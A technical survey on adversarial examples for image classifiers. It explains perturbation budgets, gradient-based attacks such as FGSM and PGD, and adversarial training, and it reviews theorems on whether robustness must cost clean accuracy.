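# Can a Model Be Robust to All Adversarial Examples Without Losing Performance?

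## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and clean accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or chosen so that a trained model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. In the standard case, an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, correctly labels a photograph of a dog. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and the classifier labels the result a truck, often with high confidence. Researchers have known since 2013 that ordinary neural networks fail this way on almost any image. They have since trained networks that fail less often, but those networks tend to make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. Researchers do not yet know whether a model can resist every adversarial example and still do its ordinary task as well as the best undefended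 model.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies these attacks as evasion because they target a trained model in use. Poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, is a separate problem with its own literature.

### Images, norms and budgets

Most of the evidence comes from three sets of labelled images. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers per image, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The test set has 10,000 images. Papers as recent as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) still use CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the classifier typically receives each one as 150,528 numbers.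 Early papers also used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

An attack test needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who can at most send it inputs and read its answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Robustness research mostly assumes white-box attackers, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret.

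Researchers commonly measure the size of a change in two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest amount by which any single value moves. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, started with these two norms because researchers had studied them most. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the threat model allows. The usual L-infinity budget is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. A budget of 8/255 means that no pixel value moves by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

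Each kind of budget allows changes that the other does not. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit but makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74, far over the L2 limit of 0.5. An attacker with that L2 budget can instead move a single value by half its range, which exceeds the L-infinity limit. When the budget is small, the experimenter can assume the correct answer has stayed the same without having anyone check the altered picture.

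### How an attacker finds an adversarial image

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and treated the search for them as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, measured by L2 norm, that makes the network assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This problem is generally too hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical routine. The method worked on every network and image they tried.

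Two of their observations have shaped the field. First, digits under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time, whereas deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Second, images built to fool one small digit network also fooled a second network of a different size, which misclassified 20.3% of them but made no errors on the unaltered images. An attacker without access to a model can therefore use a substitute model to build adversarial examples.

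Why should tiny changes have such large effects? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only arithmetic. Take a classifier that multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total score is above zero. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each move changes the score by about 0.0003, which is nothing. But all the moves push the same way, so the score falls by

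$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96.$$

A picture that scored 0.5 as a cat is no longer classified as one. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less than the worst case. Random noise is therefore a poor way to find adversarial examples or train against them. The worst-case shift also grows with the number of inputs. With weights of the same size on an ImageNet picture, even the smaller budget of 4/255 would move the score by about 24.

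Deep networks are not linear, and the example should not carry too much weight as an account of them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that a network's output bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. What survives is the recipe. A deep network has no single list of weights whose signs the attacker can read off, so the attacker uses the gradient of the loss. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on image x with correct label y. Training computes how the loss changes with the parameters and adjusts them to bring it down. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to push it up. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in one step, the fast gradient sign method:

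$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's effect, so every pixel changes by the full budget. For a linear score, this is the attack worked out above, and it is the strongest possible within the budget. For a deep network, it is a rough approximation of the strongest attack, but it works surprisingly well. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

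Since the gradient changes as the image moves, several small steps usually do more damage than a large one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard method:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here S is the set of allowed changes, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that returns the image to the allowed set. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, moves every value by α in the direction that increases the loss, clips any value more than 8/255 from the original, and repeats from the new point. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at almost the same loss. They took this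 as a sign that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence about such attacks, but they acknowledged that it cannot exclude an isolated point of much higher loss that all the runs missed.

### Two accuracies, and training for the second

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change, so one change that causes a misclassification makes the input count as a failure. Leaving the input unaltered is one of the allowed changes, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, but it can be much lower. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

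Nobody can measure robust accuracy by trying every allowed change to an image. Even if the attacker sticks to whole steps of 1/255, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or roughly 10 to the power 3,780 pictures. Experimenters instead run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper estimate, because a better attack may cause more errors. For example, one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks scored 56.1% against the single sign step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that its entries at least face the same test. For some images, a mathematical proof can show that no allowed change alters the model's correct answer. The share of test images with such a proof is called certified accuracy, and it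 is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

The main method for raising robust accuracy is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked versions of its inputs, made afresh as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For each image x with label y, drawn from the distribution D of natural data, the attacker solves the inner maximum by looking for the allowed change δ that maximizes the loss. The trainer then looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss. A model that brought this average close to zero would be both accurate and robust, since its loss would be small under every allowed change. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that PGD finds the worst change.

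For the linear classifier, the inner maximum can be solved exactly. The attacker reduces the correct answer's margin by ε Σ|wᵢ|, which is 0.96 here. Shrinking all the weights in proportion does not help the defender, because the scores shrink with them. The trainer has to move weight from pixels that each help a little to those that help a lot, which may discard useful information.

Early results left it unclear whether robustness reduces clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network partly on sign-step examples, and its error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that training on single-step examples with a large perturbation budget gave no protection against PGD. Training against PGD itself worked much better, and on MNIST it lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 99.2% to 98.8%. On CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy from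 95.2% to 87.3%, and the resulting network withstood the strongest attack they tried on fewer than half of the test images.

### What "all" and "keeping performance" can mean

The narrowest reading of "all adversarial examples" is every change within a fixed budget, such as 8/255. This reading is precise, and nearly all the theorems and leaderboards use it, but it is somewhat artificial. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pointed out that few real attackers need their changes to be invisible. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to try to get past an automatic copyright filter, since viewers will not mind the visible changes.

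A broader definition therefore covers every input that a person would still judge correctly, however far it is from any original. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest on these terms. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers with full access to it could submit any image. An attack would succeed if, for example, every human judge saw an obvious bird and the model confidently answered "bicycle". A defence would win the main prize if it survived for 90 days. Resistance to small pixel changes gives no assurance here, because slightly rotating an image of a bird is a large change by either norm, but the image still shows a bird. Without a perturbation budget, people have to decide the correct answer for each image, which makes both proofs and large-scale tests much harder.

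The broadest reading covers every strategy open to an opponent. It suits agents that act over time, such as a program that plays Go, which an opponent can exploit without tampering with any input, by making legal moves that lead to positions the program handles badly. Gilmer and colleagues described adversarial examples in general as a game between attacker and defender, in which it matters who moves first and whether the game is repeated. The defender is usually at a disadvantage because it must commit to a model before the attacker chooses an attack.

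"Keeping performance" is also ambiguous. It may mean matching a normally trained model with the same architecture (network design), which isolates the effect of the defence, or matching the best undefended model of any design, which shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing the robust model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) applied both standards to the models on RobustBench. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their clean accuracy fell short by an average of 7.6 points by the first standard and 12.0 by the second. The open problem is usually posed with the second, harder standard. The bird-or-bicycle contest set an easier one, because a model could abstain on up to a fifth of the clean images and still qualify.

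### Why the question is open

Human vision is the main reason to expect that a model could be robust without losing accuracy. People recognise ordinary photographs very well and are mostly unaffected by the changes that ruin a network's accuracy, so the two goals do not seem to conflict in principle. Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that a network with enough hidden units can approximate practically any function, including one that stays constant around each training image. The difficulty is finding such a network through training.

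Camouflage and disguise can fool people too, as Gilmer and colleagues noted. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that even people reach only about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked within the standard budget. It attributes most of the shortfall to images that no longer fit their original label. These images are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, but a benchmark still marks a model wrong for not giving the original label.

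However, attempts to combine robustness with the best clean accuracy have a long record of failure. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that no model had yet resisted adversarial examples while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs. Twelve years later, Bunzel found that none of 186 robust models matched the best undefended model's accuracy on clean images. In a 2025 presentation for NIST, Vassilev told organisations that they cannot maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness and must accept a trade-off. That is sound advice about current systems, but a claim about all possible systems needs a proof, because years of failed attempts are also what we would expect if the right method had not been found yet.

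## Theorems that set robustness against accuracy

Several groups have tried to prove that robustness conflicts with accuracy. Each assumes a distribution of inputs and labels and works out what any classifier can achieve on it. One common argument is that the most accurate predictions depend on features that an attacker can erase within the perturbation budget. Another is that, because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, nearly every input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers accept the mathematics but disagree about whether natural images meet the assumptions.

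### A task where accuracy costs robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a task with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, called features. The first feature is reliable: it equals the correct label y with probability p and the opposite label otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each comes from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is a small number η (eta) if the label is +1 and −η if it is −1:

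$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01 but leaves the mean at 0.03, so the average is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that predicts the sign of the average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the reliable feature.

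Now suppose an attacker has an L-infinity budget of 2η, here 0.06, which is small compared with the weak features' standard deviation of 1. When the label is +1, the attacker lowers every weak feature by 0.06, which moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. Their average is now centered three of its own standard deviations below zero, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attacker.

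Could a cleverer classifier combine the two kinds of feature and keep both advantages? Tsipras and colleagues proved that it could not. If a classifier's clean error is δ, then against this attacker

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier using only the reliable feature achieves.

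The bound holds because the attacker can make an input with label +1 and a correct reliable feature look exactly like a clean input with label −1 and a wrong reliable feature. Clean inputs with a wrong reliable feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must classify at least four fifths of them correctly, which it can do only by relying on the weak features instead of the reliable one. It therefore misclassifies at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them, which are 95% of all attacked inputs. More training data or a more complex classifier would not remove this limit.

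Robustness and accuracy can also conflict when no feature has a fixed failure rate. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) solves the case of two Gaussian clusters with opposite means and the same spread. If the features are independent with standard deviation 1, the best robust classifier against an L-infinity attacker ignores every feature whose mean is no larger than the attacker's budget and gives the others less weight. Suppose one feature has mean 2 and a hundred have mean 0.3. The most accurate classifier uses them all and reaches 99.98% clean accuracy, but an attacker with a budget of 0.3 cuts it to about 83%. The best robust classifier for that budget uses only the strong feature and scores 97.7% on clean inputs and 95.5% under attack. This trade-off is much milder than the first one, and perhaps closer to what researchers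 see in practice.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, looked for the condition behind such examples. It is that no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, where smooth means that small changes to the input make only small changes to the output. Write R(f) for the clean error of a classifier f and R with subscript ε for its error under attack. Then

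$$R(f) + R_\varepsilon(f) \;\ge\; \Pr\big[\,f \text{ gives a different answer somewhere within } \varepsilon \text{ of the input}\,\big].$$

If a classifier gives two different answers within the attacker's reach, at least one is wrong. So if every accurate classifier has a decision boundary close to most inputs, no accurate classifier is robust. Bahmani proved a similar inequality for regression, where the predictor outputs a number. When the target is a power of a weighted sum of the inputs, robustness gets harder to achieve as the power rises.

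This gives theorists something to check, but nobody has checked it for natural images. Bahmani also warned against generalising from the models that theorists usually analyse, because most of these models have simple, often linear, optimal predictors.

### Separated classes, richer classifiers and small budgets

Natural images may not have this structure. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between images of different classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (images from a subset of the ImageNet classes). An attacker can make two images identical only if they are at most twice the attack budget apart, because each image can move by at most one budget.

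| Dataset | Two budgets | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues first excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images from the last two datasets. In CIFAR-10, the distance between the closest pair is more than three times the two budgets combined.

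They then proved that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose that any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class, measured to the full set of images that the class could contain. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from the cats and still more than r from the dogs, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are therefore both 100%. The theorem does not apply to the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, because its classes overlap.

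Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification and attributed it to training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attack on 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. They tried to close this gap with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout raised the best clean accuracy among their robust CIFAR-10 networks from 85.6% to 86.4%, still about seven points below ordinary training.

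The separation theorem is sound, but the measurements do not fully support this conclusion. The theorem needs a gap between the classes across all possible images, and a dataset contains only a sample of them. In high dimensions, a sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap. For example, suppose we draw 50,000 inputs, each with 10,000 weak features, from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. With so many features, any two inputs almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of them, which is over 60 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, yet no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not settle the matter for the whole distribution. They correctly argued that images of different classes that lie close together must at least be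 too rare to appear in the test set, but the same would be true of the sample drawn here.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, assumed that robust classifiers exist, since people seem to classify images robustly, and suggested that the classifiers in use are too simple. The paper's first example resembles the task above. Each of n features equals the correct label with probability 0.51 and the opposite label otherwise, and the attacker may move each feature by up to 0.5. With n = 40,000, the sum of the features averages 800 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always right. But the attacker can move the sum by 20,000, which is enough to reverse the sign. Every other linear classifier also errs on at least a tenth of attacked inputs. Among linear classifiers that add up a chosen set of features, those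 that use more features are more accurate but less robust. An experimenter who tried only these would conclude that increasing accuracy makes a classifier less robust. But rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up undoes every allowed change, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

Rounding is a cheap repair that happens to suit features with two values. Nakkiran's second example has no cheap repair. Each input contains a string of n bits and one extra number, which gives the answer in a signal so faint that an attacker can erase it. An ordinary classifier reads the extra number and is always right. A robust classifier has to work out the answer from the bits, and Nakkiran chose a function for which this takes time exponential in n. So a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but nobody could run it for large n. This is worth remembering whenever someone argues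 from the existence of a robust classifier. The trade-off could vanish in principle and still bind every model that anyone can build. (How much data, size and computation robustness needs is the subject of theorems of its own.)

A theorem from October 2026 gives the optimists stronger support. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compared the classifier with the lowest clean error to the classifier with the lowest error under attack, allowing classifiers of any complexity. They proved that the two decision boundaries lie within a constant times √ε of each other, or within a constant times ε if the clean boundary is smooth in a suitable sense. An earlier bound by two of them had the form ε to the power 1/(d + 2), which is useless for images because it stays close to 1 for any realistic budget. The new result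 assumes two classes with continuous densities and requires the difference between those densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the clean boundary. It does not cover the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because the reliable feature in that task takes only two values.

So for small enough budgets, the ideal robust classifier is close to the ideal accurate one. However, the constant in the bound typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so at the standard budget of 8/255 the product of dimension and budget is about 96, while no two images are more than 1 apart in the L-infinity norm. The bound is therefore uninformative at this budget unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01. Morris and colleagues also extended the result to finite training sets, but for CIFAR-10 at this budget their guarantee would require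 more than 10 to the power 6,900 images. Even a small shift in the boundary can cross many inputs. The two Gaussian clusters above meet the theorem's conditions, yet their best robust classifier loses more than two percentage points of clean accuracy.

### Why a small set of errors lies near almost every input

The other argument uses concentration of measure and does not require fragile clues. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a set fills a fixed share of the space, almost every other point lies a short distance from it.

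The unit sphere in n dimensions shows how this works. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.018. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere and all its errors form a round cap around one pole. The cap contains the points whose first coordinate exceeds about 0.042. Half of all points have a first coordinate above 0, so they lie within about 0.042 of the cap, and 99% have one above −0.042, so they lie within about 0.084. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, half the surface is more than 1.37 away from a cap covering 1% of it.

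A round cap is also the best case, because a classical isoperimetric theorem shows that errors of any other shape with the same total area lie at least as close to the rest of the sphere. Therefore, no arrangement of the errors keeps them far from most inputs.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier must identify which sphere a point lies on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But an attack found errors by moving points only along their own sphere, which left the correct answer unchanged. On the inner sphere, a random point was on average 0.18 from the nearest error. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

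They also proved a limit for every possible classifier on this task. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is p, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.99 and n = 500, the limit is 0.10. Doubling it to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to fewer than two in a million. Networks with very different designs came close to this limit, so a better design could not have made them much more robust at the same error rate.

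This trade-off is unusual because accuracy and robustness rise together. Under the theorem, robustness requires extremely high accuracy, far higher than anyone measures on a normal test set.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument works in any concentrated space. If the errors fill a constant share of the space, such as 1%, then the points within a short distance of an error fill at least half of it, and the points within a short distance of that half fill nearly all of it. In particular, if an input consists of n independent components, an attacker can cause an error by changing a number of them proportional to √n. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks that find these errors in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a fixed power of n, so the difficulty of finding them would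 not protect a model in practice. Neither result applies directly to photographs, where neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

Two other groups dropped the requirement that the classifier make any errors on clean inputs. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, noted that a classifier with several classes must assign at least one of them no more than half of the sphere. Everything outside that region then has a different label and covers at least half of the sphere. All but a share of at most

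$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

of the sphere lies within ε of it. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exception is about 1.3 points in 10 million. So if the images of the class are spread fairly evenly over the sphere, almost all of them are either misclassified or within 0.1 of a point with a different label.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns d random numbers into a picture and never stretches distances by more than a factor L. If no class has more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images lie within 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. A typical image has length about √d, so with L = 1 and d = 10,000, a change of about 2% of that length is enough to change the label for those images.

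Both results are weaker than they look because they count any nearby change of label as a success for the attacker, whereas an adversarial example in the strict sense must keep its correct answer. If every point on the sphere had a correct label and no class covered more than half the sphere, even a perfect labeller would count as vulnerable, since nearly every point would lie close to a point that truly belongs to another class. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only points where the classifier disagrees with the truth, but their theorem then applies only to classifiers that already make some errors.

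### Escapes through concentrated data

A classifier can be both accurate and robust even on the two concentric spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited data, it learned a perfect rule and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but its boundary was wrong in most of the 500 directions and attacks succeeded. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another method, which produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

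The same paper points out that copying the label of the nearest training example fails on this task. Two random points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere and one on the inner are typically only 1.64 apart. The nearest example to a point on the outer sphere therefore usually has the wrong label, even though a gap of 0.3 separates the classes. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' existence proof avoids this failure only because it measures distances to the complete classes, whereas a learner has to infer the extent of each class from a sample.

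Gilmer and colleagues tested whether real images concentrate as points on a sphere do by looking for a counterexample in MNIST. They constructed an artificial set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the data. An ordinary network they trained had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. Such a set is possible because digit images vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others, whereas a sphere varies equally in all of them. So the number of errors a network makes on MNIST does not force those errors to lie close to the data, and their closeness is due to something else about the trained network.

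The theorem that Shafahi and colleagues proved for pixel images shows how much depends on spread. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the possible images fill a cube. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches relative to an even spread over the cube. If the classifier assigns the class no more than half of the cube, then the share of its images that are misclassified or have a differently labelled point within L2 distance ε is at least

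$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

For an even spread, U is 1, and with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 the formula gives 93%. Once U exceeds about 15, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. A class that used only half the range of four pixel values, and was otherwise spread evenly, would have U = 16. Natural images are far more restricted than that. If a class used only half the range of each of the 3,072 values, the guarantee would begin at a distance of about 18, which is 36 times the budget. For the L-infinity norm with a budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even when U is 1.

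Shafahi and colleagues recognized this escape. If images lie on a low-dimensional surface within the cube, the density is infinite and the theorem does not apply directly. They replied that the theorem does apply once the surface is thickened with a little random noise, though the thickened set may still be far too dense for the guarantee to be meaningful. They also showed that high dimension alone does not reduce robustness. Replacing every pixel of a digit image with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions. It also doubles both the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier and the L2 norm of the image, so the change needed stays the same relative to the image. Digits enlarged this way have about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 images, yet adversarial training worked far better on them. Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference to the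 greater variety of CIFAR-10 images. They said that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

Fawzi and colleagues estimated their limit for CIFAR-10 using a trained generator that took 100 random numbers per image. By their estimate, any classifier must be vulnerable on a quarter of the images to changes of at most 10% of the image's length. For the adversarially trained network they tested, changes of 0.2% were enough, which is fifty times smaller. So even if the estimate is accurate, the limit does not explain why current networks are as fragile as they are.

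Bhagoji and colleagues showed how to calculate the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve on a given dataset with two classes of equal size. If an attacker can turn two images from different classes into the same picture, no classifier can get both right. When as many such pairs as possible are formed, using each image at most once, every pair forces at least one error. With 5,000 images per class and at most 1,000 pairs, robust error on the dataset is therefore at least 10%, and they proved that some classifier achieves this bound. For continuous distributions, the same reasoning becomes a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Moving a unit of probability costs 0 if the attacker can make the two inputs coincide and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest total cost, the lowest possible robust error is (1 − C)/2. *Classifier-independent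 Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) later used optimal transport to derive explicit bounds from the geometry of the classes.

Yang and colleagues noted that the lowest possible robust error on these datasets is zero at the usual budgets. The distances between images imply this, since no two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes lie within twice the budget of each other. Bhagoji and colleagues also found that the gap between trained networks and the theoretical limit widens as the budget grows, most of all on CIFAR-10. These calculations rule out one explanation for the poor results, that benchmark images of different classes can be perturbed into the same image. But they have the same weakness as the separation measurements, because a classifier that memorised the dataset could reach zero robust error on it. The calculated limit would also be zero for a sample from the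 impossible task of Tsipras and colleagues.

### From chosen distributions to natural images

A theorem about one distribution can refute a general claim. Tsipras and colleagues refuted the claim that enough data and a good enough method must always produce a classifier that is both robust and as accurate as possible. Nakkiran's rounding example shows that a trade-off among the classifiers someone has tried does not imply a trade-off in the task itself. Neither result establishes whether image recognition has such a trade-off. To apply a theorem to photographs, someone would have to show that photographs satisfy its assumptions. Shafahi and colleagues think that the exact distribution of natural images is unknowable, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether it is concentrated.

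Human vision indirectly tests the assumptions behind these theorems. Fawzi and colleagues pointed out that their theorem covers every classifier, including people. If people do resist small changes, then natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs. Likewise, if people are accurate and robust at a given budget, the assumptions of any theorem that rules this out for every classifier cannot all be true.

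This does not rule out a trade-off at the top of the accuracy range, where I find the first argument hard to dismiss. Tsipras and colleagues observed that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

In the worked example, a robust classifier reaches only 95% accuracy, while a fragile one reaches 99.9%. If the last few points of accuracy on a photograph benchmark also come from clues smaller than the attacker's budget, a robust model could match human accuracy and still be less accurate than the best undefended model. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks depend on such clues.

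## Theorems on the data, model size and computation that robustness needs

An accurate and robust classifier of photographs may exist but be hard to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. The theorems so far mostly concern whether a robust classifier exists. Others concern what finding one requires in data, computation, model size and the kind of predictor that training must be free to produce.

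### Training data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples ordinary and robust learning need on the same task. Each input has d features. In a simple case, each feature has mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other, but the learner does not know which class has which mean for each feature. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4) obscures these means.

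With d = 10,000 and noise of standard deviation 5, a learner with a single labelled example can use that example's values as weights, reversing their signs if the label is −1. On a new input from class +1, the weighted sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so its sign is right more than 99.9% of the time. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute value is about 4. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can therefore lower the sum by about 20,000, which fools the classifier almost every time. Averaging ten examples cancels much of the noise, so the attacker can lower the sum by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy rises to about 99.6%.

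In general, for moderate budgets ε, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If the number n of examples is below a constant times

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d},$$

the robust error is essentially 50% or more, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The attacker does not even need to know the classifier, because the proof uses just one fixed change per class. At a fixed budget, robust learning thus needs about √d times more data than ordinary learning. That factor would be 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, if photographs behaved like this task.

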